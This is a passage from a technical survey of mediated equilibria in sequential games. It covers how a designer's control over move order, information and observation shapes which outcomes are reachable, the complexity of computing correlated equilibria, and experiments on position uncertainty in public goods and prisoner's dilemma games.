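Later work has mostly studied related problems in which some part of the game stays fixed. *Information design in multistage games* varies what players learn but not when they move. *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (2026) keeps the stages fixed and lets everyone see the current state and the history. Its designer knows nothing that the two agents don't, and can influence them only by recommending actions. Following the recommendations must be optimal for the agents at every time and after every history.

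Another obstacle is that states and actions, such as costs and prices, are often continuous. Sequential equilibrium is defined using trembles that give every action positive probability, which is impossible when a player has uncountably many actions. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) extends the concept to infinite games in which information changes continuously with past actions. It builds on a result of Myerson and Reny for finite games in which chance gives all its moves positive probability. In these games, sequential equilibria are the limits of strategies that give every action positive probability and under which every player does nearly as well as he can at each information set. A mediator who reacts to the smallest deviation from a recommended price seems to violate the continuity condition, since a tiny change in the price completely changes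 what the next player hears.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, ask when even a very powerful intermediary can add nothing. Their intermediary acts for the players and can have all the others punish anyone who opts out, even if punishing lowers their own payoffs. The paper shows when only one distribution gives each player at least what he could guarantee himself alone. This happens exactly when, after a suitable rescaling of payoffs, one action profile gives a higher total than any other and each player can guarantee his payoff from that profile by playing his own action in it. Any other outcome would lower the total, so someone would get less than his guarantee.

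Their result is stated for known payoffs and without reference to the order of moves, but it also applies to sequential play. Each player can secure his guaranteed payoff with a single action, even if he has to move first and the others see what he does. The reasoning also extends to unknown states if the same profile and the same rescaling work in every state. Each player can then take his action from that profile without knowing the state, and neither information nor timing can lead to a different outcome. The suspects' game fails the condition because mutual silence gives both suspects more than they can guarantee by confessing.

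## Working with an order of moves that is already fixed

A designer often cannot choose the order of moves. Suppose police rules make the prosecutor visit player 1 first. Player 2 then knows that he moves last and that nobody can punish him, so he confesses. Player 1 expects this and confesses too. In the test for a freely chosen order, this rule sets every weight m₂ to zero, and only mutual confession passes, whatever the payoffs. A fixed order is less restrictive in chicken. If player 1 always moves first, the probability that both drivers swerve can be up to twice the probability that only player 1 goes straight.

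The designer can still control what the players learn and what a mediator tells them. The outcome distributions the designer can reach this way depend on whether the mediator sees the players' moves or has to ask about them.

### A mediator who sees every move

In *Information design in multistage games*, Makris and Renou (2023) consider a designer who takes the stages of a game as given and can only add information. They mention the weekly auctions in which central banks lend to financial institutions. An outsider can look up the auction rules but doesn't know what the bidders know. In their simplest game, player 1 chooses T or B, and then player 2 chooses L or R.

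| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gets exactly 1 more from B than from T. So if player 2 learns nothing before he moves, player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses R, and each gets 1. If player 2 sees player 1's move, he answers T with L and B with R, so player 1 chooses T and each gets 2.

Player 1 does better still if player 2 learns only whether player 1 obeyed. The mediator tosses a fair coin and privately tells player 1 to choose T or B. The mediator then recommends L to player 2 if player 1 obeyed and R otherwise. When player 1 hears "B", he gets 3 by obeying, which is his highest payoff. When he hears "T", he gets 2 by obeying and 1 by switching to B, because player 2 will then play R. When player 2 hears "L", he thinks T and B are equally likely, so L gives him 1 on average, the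 same as R. Player 1 gets 2.5 on average. No other information for player 2 can give player 1 more. Player 2 can always get 1 by playing R, and no lottery over the four cells that gives player 2 at least 1 is better for player 1.

An earlier version of the paper, Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, gives the full set of reachable distributions. If μ is the probability of each cell, they are the distributions with

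μ(T, L) ≥ μ(B, L), μ(B, R) ≥ μ(T, R) and μ(T, L) ≥ μ(T, R).

The first two inequalities make player 2 willing to obey "L" and "R". The third makes player 1 willing to obey "T" instead of playing B, which guarantees him a payoff of 1.

If player 2 moves first instead, only (B, R) is reachable. Player 1 moves last and always chooses B, so player 2 chooses R. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so a designer who has only the table cannot tell which targets he can reach.

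If the mediator controlled the order, he could drop the second inequality. For example, he could reach (T, L) and (T, R) with probability one half each. When the target is (T, R), the mediator visits player 2 first and recommends R. If player 2 switches to L, the mediator has player 1 choose B, which leaves player 2 with 0. When the target is (T, L), the mediator visits player 1 first. Player 1 gets 1 on average from obeying "T" and would get 1 from B, so he is indifferent and willing to obey. If player 1 always moved first, this lottery would fail, because player 2 would infer from "R" that player 1 had chosen T and would switch to L.

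In what Makris and Renou call an *expansion* of a game, players receive extra private signals at each stage, and these signals may depend on everything that has happened so far. Their main theorem shows that the Nash equilibria of all expansions together produce exactly the distributions that a mediator can produce if he sees every state, signal and action and privately recommends actions stage by stage. This extends Bayes correlated equilibrium from simultaneous games to games with several stages. The mediator must be able to wait until each stage to recommend its actions. If he gave each player a complete strategy before play began, he could not make player 2's action depend on whether player 1 obeyed, and only (B, R) would be possible.

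Extra signals may give players information about events but may not affect those events. Suppose a single player chooses between an action that succeeds with probability 1/2 and another that succeeds with probability 1/6. Success is worth 1, so his highest expected payoff is 1/2. Suppose he now sees a fair coin toss before choosing. On heads, the first action always succeeds and the second always fails. On tails, the first always fails and the second succeeds with probability 1/3. Each action's overall probability of success is unchanged, but the player's highest expected payoff rises to (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3. In the original game, chance determines success only after he acts, so no earlier signal could have predicted it. The theorem excludes the coin because it changes the game.

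### A mediator who has to ask

In the multistage games that Roger Myerson introduced in 1986, the mediator usually depends on what players tell him. Each stage has four steps:

1. Each player privately observes a signal, whose probabilities may depend on all earlier signals and actions.
2. Each player sends the mediator a private report.
3. The mediator sends each player a private message.
4. Each player takes an action.

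The designer chooses only the communication. Payoffs depend on signals and actions but not on reports or messages. A player may have only one possible action at some stages, so the model includes games in which players take turns.

In the game with T, B, L and R, the designer can then reach only (B, R). If the mediator tells player 1 to choose T, player 1 can choose B and report that he chose T. The mediator will recommend the same action to player 2 either way, and B gives player 1 one unit more than T. To reach anything else, the designer has to observe player 1's move.

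Françoise Forges proved in 1986 that every outcome a designer can reach in Nash equilibrium with some system of messages is also the outcome of a *canonical* equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players report only what they have seen and done, the mediator replies only with recommended actions, and players who have been honest so far remain honest and obey.

To see why, suppose each player in an equilibrium of some complicated system has an assistant who knows his equilibrium strategy. The player tells the assistant what he has seen and done, and the assistant sends the reports the strategy calls for, reads the replies, and tells the player which action to take. If the player could gain by lying to his assistant, he could have made the same gain in the original game by acting as if the lie were true, which equilibrium rules out. So he is honest and obedient. Merging all the assistants with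 the mediator gives a canonical equilibrium with the same outcome. The designer therefore only has to solve a finite list of linear inequalities.

### Codominated actions

As with a freely chosen order, Nash equilibrium allows threats that nobody would carry out. Myerson excluded these by first removing actions that players could never be willing to take. Given what a player has seen and done, an action is *codominated* if no belief about the past and the mediator's plans would make him willing to take it when everyone avoids codominated actions at later stages.

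Under this definition, a player may believe that someone has already made a foolish mistake, but he must expect sensible play from now on. Salcedo makes the same distinction between past and future play in his necessary test.

The prefix "co" indicates that actions must be examined together, as a set. Several players may act at the same stage, and one player's action may make sense only if another player takes an action that also needs justifying. If the mediator sometimes recommends actions from a codominated set at one stage but never does so later, at least one player who hears such a recommendation will want to disobey it.

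To find these actions, we start at the last stage and remove every action that no belief about the past can justify. We then move back one stage and repeat, allowing only the remaining actions in later stages. Once we reach the first stage, we solve the Nash inequalities for the reduced game. Myerson proved that we can ignore deviations to codominated actions without wrongly counting a plan as an equilibrium.

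The game with T, B, L and R shows how the result depends on the order and on what the mediator sees.

| Who moves first | Codominated at the last stage | Codominated at the first stage | Reachable distributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1, and the mediator sees his move | None | None | All that satisfy the three inequalities |
| Player 1, and the mediator relies on his report | None | T | Only (B, R) |
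| Player 2 | T | L | Only (B, R) |

When player 1 moves first, player 2 may believe that player 1 chose T, which justifies L, or B, which justifies R. If the mediator sees the move, he can promise player 1 that L will follow T and R will follow B, which justifies choosing T. If the mediator relies on reports, player 1 can play B, report T, and still get L, so T is codominated. Player 2 can still play L, since player 1 might have chosen T by mistake.

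When player 2 moves first, he cannot react to player 1's choice, so player 1 will not choose T. Player 2 must therefore expect B. He then gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so L is codominated too.

### Why recommendations alone may not be enough

Myerson's result used his own solution concept, *sequential communication equilibrium*. It allows a player to believe that a mistake by the mediator is correlated with another player's secret mistake, even if the mediator could not have known about that player's mistake. In a sequential equilibrium, mistakes are independent, so the mediator's mistakes can depend only on what he has observed or heard. It was unclear whether this stricter rule for beliefs would exclude some outcomes.

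Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that an outcome is implementable in sequential equilibrium exactly when it comes from a canonical Nash equilibrium in which players never take codominated actions, on or off the equilibrium path. But the designer may need a richer set of messages than the canonical one to implement it in sequential equilibrium, as their free pass example shows.

In that game, player 1 gains 1 if his choice differs from the mediator's, loses 3 if he chooses C, and loses 1 if player 2 punishes him. Player 2 sees only whether the choices differ, and loses 1 by punishing unless player 1 chose C and then saw the signal p. In the target, the choices always match and player 2 never punishes.

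C is codominated because it gives player 1 at most −2, while A gives him at least −1. If the choices match, player 1 cannot have chosen C, because the mediator never does, so punishing is codominated for player 2. If the choices differ, player 1 may have chosen C and seen p, in which case punishing does not lower player 2's payoff. Punishing is then not codominated, even though only a codominated action can justify it, because player 1 would already have taken that action. The threat to punish whenever the choices differ is therefore allowed, and the theorem implies that some system of messages supports it.

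Direct communication cannot do this, because player 1, once he has chosen C, reports whatever makes punishment least likely, which leaves player 2 at most 50% sure of p. The mediator cannot avoid this. He cannot recommend C, even by mistake, because players in a canonical equilibrium obey every recommendation and player 1 would never obey that one. He also cannot give up punishment after a report of C, because player 1 could then choose between A and B at random and always report C. Player 1 would differ from the mediator half the time without being punished, and would get 1/2 on average instead of the target's 0.

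The free pass removes player 1's reason to lie. Sugaya and Wolitzky use trembles in which the three mistakes involving the pass have probability 1/k each and any other mistake by player 1 has probability 1/k⁴. With these trembles, when the mediator asks player 2 to punish, he believes that player 1 chose C and saw p with probability about (k + 1)/(k + 4), which is 97% if k is 100.

At 97%, player 2 would still refuse, since he gains nothing from punishing the right case and loses 1 from punishing the wrong one. He is willing only in the limit, where he is indifferent. The example would also work if he gained 0.5 from punishing the right case, because he would then need to be only two thirds sure. With k equal to 100, the free pass could then convince him, while direct communication still could not.

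The designer can avoid adding a message here by using "C" as the free pass, since player 1 would never obey it as a recommendation. The set of messages stays the same, but player 1 no longer obeys all of them. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example so that the mediator sometimes has to use "C" as an actual recommendation, which leaves no spare message. They also prove that one extra message to each player at each stage is always enough.

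Their general proof mixes the target equilibrium with a second one that occurs with vanishing probability. In the second equilibrium, the extra message leads players to report their mistakes honestly, and the mediator uses these reports to create the beliefs that justify each punishment. The hardest case is a player who is surprised twice, because the explanation that justified his first action may conflict with the one needed for his second. In the proof, he concludes after the second surprise that the first recommendation was a slip and that he might have done better to ignore it.

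The theorem also implies that sequential equilibrium and the version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium based on conditional probability systems produce the same outcomes in these games, because the mediator can create any correlation that the looser concept allows. Direct communication is always enough for the looser concept. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open what happens in games without common stages, such as those of Doval and Ely, so their result doesn't close the gap between the tests for a freely chosen order.

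### Games where recommendations are enough

Direct communication fails only when the mediator needs information that a player has reason to hide. Sugaya and Wolitzky identify several classes of games where this problem does not arise. In four of them, every Nash outcome is also the outcome of a canonical sequential equilibrium, so the designer need not look for codominated actions at all:

- Only one player acts.
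- No player can ever be certain that another has deviated.
- Each player acts once, and his payoff depends only on the state and his own action. Diners who choose a restaurant one after another on an app's advice are roughly in this position.
- Players only report private information and the mediator makes every decision, as in many auctions.

Finitely repeated games with known payoffs belong to a fifth class, in which payoffs add up across periods and do not depend on signals. Threats must still be credible, so Nash equilibrium is too permissive. But the same actions are codominated after every history, and the mediator can justify a punishment without asking what happened.

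These results assume that the mediator can make mistakes. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* shows that some of Myerson's outcomes can't be reached if he never makes them. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, the first three classes are unaffected, and in the fourth the designer can still get as close to the outcome as he likes.

Players who act simultaneously may be able to replace a mediator by talking to one another first. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that n players can do this in sequential equilibrium if n is more than 3k, where k is the size of the largest coalition that might deviate together. Four players are therefore enough if players might deviate only individually.

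### Mediators who only speak

*Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) defines a solution concept for mediators that can give advice during play but cannot listen or react. Before the game starts, a device draws an action for every information set. A player learns the action for an information set only when he reaches that set, and in equilibrium he wants to take that action.

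The timing of recommendations matters because a player who knows less has fewer profitable deviations. If he learned all his recommendations at the start, he could use the later ones to decide whether to disobey the earlier ones. But the device fixes all its advice in advance, so the advice cannot change after a deviation that the next player does not see. In the game with T, B, L and R, where player 2 has a single information set, the device can produce only (B, R).

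*Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2024) compares several equilibrium concepts by what a player considering a deviation can find out.

| Equilibrium concept | What a deviating player can learn from the mediator |
| --- | --- |
| Normal-form coarse correlated | Nothing |
| Extensive-form correlated | The recommendation at each decision point he reaches |
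| Communication | One recommendation at each decision point he reaches, after a true or false report of where he is |
| Linear correlated | The same, but he can ask as many questions as he likes, at any time |
| Normal-form correlated | His complete recommended strategy |

Each row gives the player at least as many ways to deviate as the row above, so the equilibrium conditions become stricter down the table. In Myerson's model, the mediator can also use one player's report when he advises another, an advantage that the row for communication equilibrium leaves out.

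### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 2²⁰, or about a million, complete strategies, so two such players have about a trillion pairs of strategies. A linear programme with a variable for each pair is far too large, so a practical method depends on whether a shorter description exists. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some power of the size of the game tree.

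von Stengel and Forges found such a description for extensive-form correlated equilibrium when there are two players with perfect recall and no chance moves. A polynomial number of linear constraints then describes the whole set, so a designer can quickly find the equilibrium he likes best. They also proved that no such description exists for games with chance moves, or for normal-form correlated equilibrium, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding just one extensive-form correlated equilibrium is easier. Huang and von Stengel showed in 2008 that this takes polynomial time with any number of players, even when chance moves.

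The designer's problem is easier when the mediator can receive messages from the players as well as send them. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) shows how to find the best communication equilibrium in polynomial time, even though this mediator has more options than a device that only sends advice. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the mediator's freedom to pass information between players. A mediator who can use every message received is like an additional player with perfect recall, whose strategy can be described compactly by linear constraints. A device that only sends advice must correlate its advice to different players without letting one player's advice depend on where another player is in the game, which is much harder to describe.

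These are Nash equilibria of the game with the mediator. A designer who needs credible threats must first remove the codominated actions and may then need the extra message.

Recent results on normal-form correlated equilibrium are mostly discouraging. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) studies how hard it is to decide whether any equilibrium reaches a given value, such as a minimum total payoff. This is easier for correlated equilibrium than for Nash equilibrium in a payoff table, but strictly harder in a game tree if two complexity classes are different, as most researchers think they are. One reason is that a Nash equilibrium needs only a few probabilities for each information set, whereas a correlated equilibrium may need one for every combination of complete strategies.

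Even the complexity of finding a single normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree was unknown for nearly two decades. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) reports that polynomial-time methods exist if the designer accepts a fixed margin of error, but that the problem was open for greater precision. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that the problem belongs to the class PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is among the hardest problems in that class, so finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree is no harder.

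Their algorithm produces an equilibrium that mixes relatively few combinations of strategies, at most about the square of the tree's size. They also show that finding one this compact is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. Any fast exact method would therefore probably have to look for equilibria that mix many more combinations.

Players can also approach some of these equilibria by learning. If each player keeps adjusting his strategy until no deviation of a certain kind would have done noticeably better in hindsight, the long-run frequencies of play approach the corresponding equilibrium in the table. For linear correlated equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues give a method whose average shortfall after T rounds is of order d²/√T, where d measures the size of a player's decision tree. Each round takes roughly as long as multiplying two d-by-d matrices, whereas the bound for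 the previous method grew as d¹⁰.

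## Building the mechanism: hidden order, many players and limited observation

When a designer can choose the order of moves, the tests assume that the mechanism works perfectly. Someone has to draw the order with odds that every player accepts, prevent each player from working out his position, and see each action before the next player chooses. A lawyer with two clients can plausibly do this, but it is harder with ten players, or when players know the time, which could help them work out their positions.

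### Many players who don't know their position

In Nishihara's prisoner's dilemma, n players choose in turn whether to cooperate or defect. They move in a random order, with every order equally likely. Nobody learns his position, but as soon as anyone defects, all the players who have yet to move find out. Each player plans to cooperate unless he hears of a defection.

A player who has heard nothing gets the full-cooperation payoff, c, if he follows the plan. If he defects from position k, the k − 1 players before him have already cooperated and everyone after him will defect. Call his payoff in that case d(k − 1). Everyone hears nothing on path, so silence gives him no clue about his position, and each position has probability 1/n. He therefore cooperates if

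c ≥ [d(0) + d(1) + … + d(n − 1)]/n.

The payoff from full cooperation must be at least as large as the average payoff from defecting across the positions. With two suspects, d(0) is b and d(1) is G, which gives the earlier condition for a fair coin.

A player who has heard of a defection cannot restore cooperation, because everyone after him has heard of it too. Defecting is then his best choice, so the threat is credible.

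If all players have the same payoffs, changing the odds of each order cannot help. Making one player less likely to move late makes another more likely to, as with two suspects.

Now suppose each player can contribute one unit to a public good or keep it. Each unit contributed produces a total return of r, which all n players share equally, where r is between 1 and n. Then c is r − 1 and d(k − 1) is r(k − 1)/n, so the condition is

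r − 1 ≥ r(n − 1)/(2n), which means r ≥ 2n/(n + 1).

The return must be at least 4/3 for two players and 20/11, or about 1.82, for ten. It never has to exceed 2, however large the group. A player who contributes preserves his own contribution and all later ones. That is (n + 1)/2 contributions on average, each worth r/n to him. In a group of ten with r = 1.82, he gets back only 18% of his own unit, but the later contributions make up the difference.

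Two suspects with the same payoffs never cooperate when they fail the condition, but larger groups can do better. Nishihara (2008), in *The Expected Number of Cooperators in the N‐Person Prisoners’ Dilemma*, shows that a type of trigger strategy maximizes the expected number of cooperators, and that the maximum sometimes involves imperfect cooperation.

For example, suppose contributing costs 1, and each of three players gets a benefit of 0.9 from one contribution, 1.8 from two and 1.85 from three. If all three contribute, each gets 0.85, but defecting gives (0 + 0.9 + 1.8)/3 = 0.9 on average, so full cooperation fails. If a mediator asks only two players, chosen at random, to contribute, each of them gets 0.8 from obeying and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 from defecting. This 0.35 advantage from obeying lets the mediator ask all three to contribute 82% of the time and two the rest of the time, so the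 average number of contributors is about 2.8.

For other targets, Salcedo extends the two-player inequalities by replacing the odds of going first with a probability for each complete order. A player who deviates faces the intended actions of everyone before him and the worst combination of actions from everyone after him. The linear programme grows quickly with the number of players. With ten players and two actions each, it has about 3.7 billion weights, one for each pairing of the 3,628,800 possible orders with the 1,024 action profiles. Nishihara's condition avoids this problem because it treats all players alike.

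### Players who see only a few earlier choices

In Nishihara's model, someone must tell every remaining player about a defection. Gallice and Monzón (2018) drop this requirement in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*. In their public good game, each player sees how many of the m players immediately before him contributed, but does not know his position unless he sees fewer than m choices. He contributes unless he sees a defection.

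A player who sees m contributions knows that he is not among the first m players. He is equally likely to be in any of the remaining positions, so by contributing he preserves (n − m + 1)/2 contributions on average, including his own. He is willing to contribute if

r ≥ 2[1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)], which is the same as r ≥ 2n/(n − m + 1).

The table gives the minimum return for a group of ten.

| What a player sees | Positions he may be in | Minimum r |
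| --- | --- | --- |
| Only whether anyone has defected (Nishihara) | 1 to 10 | 1.82 |
| The last choice | 2 to 10 | 2 |
| The last two choices | 3 to 10 | 2.22 |
| The last five choices | 6 to 10 | 3.33 |

Seeing more makes cooperation harder because a player who sees more learns that he is late in the order. Gallice and Monzón also prove that below their threshold nobody contributes in any equilibrium. A player's choice can at most determine whether everyone after him contributes or defects, and under their plan it already does. They suggest that a charity whose return is too low could match part of each donation.

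The threat to defect needs more care than in Nishihara's model, because a player who sees a defection may be able to hide it from those after him. Suppose m is 2 and he sees one contribution and one defection, without knowing which came first. If the defection came first, his successor will not see it, so contributing would restore cooperation. But that history requires two mistakes, a defection and then a contribution by a player who saw it, while the opposite order requires only one. With equally likely trembles, he is certain that the defection came second, so he defects.

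When m is 1, a player who sees a defection can always restore cooperation by contributing. If r is above 3 − 3/(n + 1), he would want to do so, and the threat to defect would not be credible. Gallice and Monzón solve this by having players forgive a defection with some probability. Later players may then restore cooperation anyway, so a player who sees a defection has less reason to contribute himself, and the right probability makes him indifferent between contributing and defecting.

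### Position uncertainty in the laboratory

Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position uncertainty in a sequential public goods game*, tested this model with 96 subjects in groups of four, with r = 3. Each subject played ten rounds, in a new group each time, and said in advance what they would do after each possible sample. In one treatment, subjects saw the last two choices without knowing their position; in another, they saw only the last choice; and in the third, they saw the last two choices and knew their position.

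Subjects who saw only the last choice contributed 82% of the time after a contribution and 54% after a defection. The theory predicts 100% and 53%. The close match after a defection is weak evidence for the theory, because a mixture of people who always forgive and people who never do would also produce it. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that only about a quarter of subjects in this treatment followed the theory. Most of the rest either always contributed or contributed when someone in their sample had.

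These percentages also show whether contributing was profitable. A player must induce at least n/r − 1 = 1/3 of an additional contribution to recover his cost. Contributing instead of defecting made the next player 28 percentage points more likely to contribute. If each later player responds to the one before him at the same rate, the first player induces about 0.38 additional contributions, but a player who doesn't know his position induces only about 0.21 on average. A purely selfish player who knew how the others behaved would therefore have contributed only in the first position.

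Subjects contributed less when they knew their position, but still more than the zero that theory predicts. They contributed an average of 5.8 tokens out of 10, compared with 6.8 when their position was hidden and they also saw two choices.

Riyanto, Roy and Wong (2025), in *Does position uncertainty foster cooperation?*, found that hiding positions did not raise contributions. They had 288 students play forty rounds in groups of eight. With r equal to 5, about five of the eight contributed, whether they saw two or five earlier choices without knowing their position or saw every earlier choice and knew it. Subjects in all three treatments contributed more than those who saw nothing. With r equal to 3, contributions fell by about two per group. Theory predicts that nobody contributes at this return when players see five choices, since the threshold is then 4, but subjects who saw five contributed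 as much as those who saw two. Hiding positions may still have helped sustain contributions, which declined less over the forty rounds when positions were hidden.

Results for the prisoner's dilemma are worse for the theory. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) had 85 subjects play in groups of five, each paired with the other four. In each pairing, each player earned 500 tokens if both cooperated and 100 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 600 and the cooperator 50. If the others follow the theory, a player who sees two cooperators and doesn't know his position expects 2,000 tokens from cooperating and 1,900 from defecting.

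Subjects who did not know their position cooperated about 38% of the time after seeing two cooperators, 37% after seeing one and 41% after seeing none. Later players did not reward cooperation, so a selfish player did better by defecting. The statistical model classifies 48% of subjects as free-riders and about 28% as following the theory.

Vyrastekova and Funaki (2018), in *Cooperation in a sequential dilemma game*, tested Nishihara's arrangement, in which players learn whether anyone before them has defected. According to Anwar and colleagues, the players in this experiment, in groups of five, free-rode extensively, and knowing their position in the sequence made no difference.

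A hidden order is therefore unlikely to produce cooperation by itself. In the public good experiments, seeing earlier choices and having a high return mattered more. Players may need to see only one earlier choice. *See No Evil* (2011) found that, under increasing returns, team members who saw only the previous decision cooperated at least as much as those who saw all earlier decisions.

### Mediators with less control

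A designer can adapt the test to a weaker mediator by changing w₁(x′), the payoff that player 1 expects if he moves first and deviates to x′. Salcedo considers two such mediators.

Suppose first that the mediator controls when he gives advice but not when players act. A player who wants to deviate can wait until the mediator has left. The mediator knows that the player did not obey, but not what he will do instead, so the punishment cannot depend on the deviation. Salcedo replaces w₁(x′) with player 1's *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff that player 2 can hold him to when player 1 chooses his best reply to player 2's action, which may be random.

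This can make a target fail that would otherwise pass. In the example below, the target is (X, K). The payoffs shown are player 1's, and player 2's are the mirror image.

| Player 1's payoff | Player 2: K | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: X | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1: Y | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Player 1: Z | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the mediator sees the deviation, he punishes Y with L and Z with R, so a player who deviates gets 0 when moving first and 4 when moving second. Player 1 then obeys if his chance of going first is at least 3/8, and the mediator can give both players that chance. If the mediator cannot see the deviation, the best he can do is have player 2 choose L or R at random, which gives a player who deviates when moving first 2. Each player then needs a 3/4 chance of going first, which they cannot both have.

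As Salcedo says, this weaker mediator can achieve just as much when each player has at most two actions, because a player with two actions can disobey in only one way. But his formula for this case is too strict. In chicken, it gives a driver who should have swerved a payoff of 2, as if he could swerve once he knew that the other driver was going straight. A driver who goes straight without knowing this gets 0.

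Suppose instead that everyone sees every deviation. The punisher will then choose only a best reply to the deviation, so Salcedo replaces w₁(x′) with player 1's lowest payoff from x′ against any such reply.

The table compares the punishment terms, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma.

| The mediator's position | Punishment term | Confessing | Going straight in chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
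| Sees deviations privately | Worst payoff from that action | 1 | 0 |
| Controls only when he gives advice | Minimax payoff | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone sees deviations | Worst payoff among best replies | 1 | 7 |

The suspects can cooperate in all three cases, since confession is the best reply to confession. In chicken, if deviations are public, the drivers can't both always swerve, because the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve. The most that both drivers can get falls from 6 to 5.25, the same as in correlated equilibrium. The worst outcome is still possible, because if a driver who is meant to go straight openly swerves, the other driver's best reply is to go straight, so that punishment remains credible.

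### Clocks that reveal the order

Salcedo assumes that choices are instantaneous and leaves open what happens when players can keep track of time. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping track of time can lead both suspects to confess. Suppose the prosecutor makes at most one visit an hour, both suspects can see a clock, and the law sets a last hour for visits. A suspect visited in the last hour knows that he is second, so he confesses. A suspect visited an hour earlier knows that if his accomplice is still to come, the accomplice will confess anyway, so he confesses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier hour, however the prosecutor randomizes the schedule.

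Cooperation is possible if there is no last hour. Suppose that in each hour, if the visits have not yet started, the prosecutor starts them with probability s and makes the second visit an hour later. In any hour after the first, a visited suspect believes he is first with probability (1 − s)/(2 − s). With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, he cooperates only if this probability is at least 1/3, so s can be at most 1/2. But the probability is always below 1/2, so this schedule cannot make suspects with payoffs of 10, 5, 0 and −10 cooperate, because they need exactly 1/2.

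A simpler fix is to make the time less informative, for instance by holding both visits within a short period and keeping the suspects from seeing a clock. Gallice and Monzón show how much players can know about their positions before cooperation fails. In their extension, each player gets a signal that gives his true position with probability λ and otherwise a random wrong one. The player who gets a signal that he is last is the hardest to persuade. In a group of ten where players see two earlier choices, the minimum return needed for cooperation rises from 2.22 with an uninformative signal to about 3.6 when λ is 0.5 and 7.6 when λ is 0.9.

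Subjects in Riyanto and colleagues' laboratory would have guessed that they were later in the order if they waited longer, so the researchers asked each subject in advance what he would do after each possible sample, and a computer worked out what happened. This hides the order, but outside the laboratory it breaks the rule that a player must know which action he is choosing. It also lets players make threats without having to decide later whether to carry them out. People may not behave very differently under the two methods, though. Anwar and colleagues used both with the same subjects, who cooperated 43% of the time when they planned in advance and 46% when they chose in turn, a difference that was not statistically significant.

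### Mistakes in observing actions

Salcedo also leaves imperfect observation open, but the two-player case is easy to work out. Suppose the mediator misreads the first mover's action with probability ε, in either direction, and a fair coin decides the order. A suspect with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 hears "stay silent". If he is first, silence gives him 3(1 − ε), because the mediator may wrongly tell his accomplice to confess. Confessing gives him 1 + 3ε, because the mediator may miss it. If he is second, which is now slightly less likely, silence gives him 3 and confessing gives him 4. He stays silent if

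(2 − 6ε) − (1 − ε) ≥ 0, which means ε ≤ 1/5.

The mediator can therefore be wrong up to one time in five and the players will still cooperate. With payoffs of 10, 5, 0 and −10, they cooperate only if the mediator is never wrong.

In chicken, errors can help. If the target is for both drivers to swerve, the mediator will sometimes tell the second driver to go straight even though the first has swerved. These errors make the punishment credible, just as a small deliberate lottery does, and both drivers still obey "swerve" as long as ε is at most one half. The drawback is that sometimes only one of them swerves.

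False alarms do more damage in large groups. In Nishihara's arrangement, a single false report of a defection makes everyone after it defect. With ten players and a 5% chance of misreading each cooperator, all ten cooperate only 63% of the time, even if everyone follows the plan. Salcedo concedes that perfect and costless observation becomes less plausible as the number of players grows. The designer can make observation less demanding by letting players see only their immediate predecessors, as Gallice and Monzón do. When players see just one earlier choice, forgiveness also lets cooperation recover after a mistake. But their theorem assumes that players see those choices correctly, so it does not establish how much error the group can tolerate.

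### Mediators whom players don't trust

Players also have to believe that the mediator will follow the instructions he has been given. If he secretly tells player 1 that player 1 is second, player 1 will confess. The mediator may also have preferences about the punishment. Once one suspect has confessed, a lawyer who wants the best for the other suspect will tell him to confess too, since this gives him 1 instead of 0. In chicken, a mediator who cares about the drivers will not tell the second to go straight if the first already has, because they would crash. If the drivers realize this, the threat has no effect.

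As a possible repair, the players could talk to each other directly. Talk can replace the mediator's private lottery but not his observation of actions, because a suspect who has confessed has every reason to say that he kept quiet. If the suspects can talk between visits, they may also reveal the order. The earlier result on replacing a mediator with talk is for players who act simultaneously, and does not cover a mediator who controls the order and watches what people do.

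The designer can instead rely on evidence that players cannot fake, such as the prosecutor's signed confession, or let players see some earlier choices for themselves. Salcedo also does not settle whether players can produce the rest of the mediator's information openly, without trusting anyone. He points to work on secure computation by Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski (2005) as a possible approach.

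## Excluding unwanted equilibria, and letting the mechanism assign outcomes

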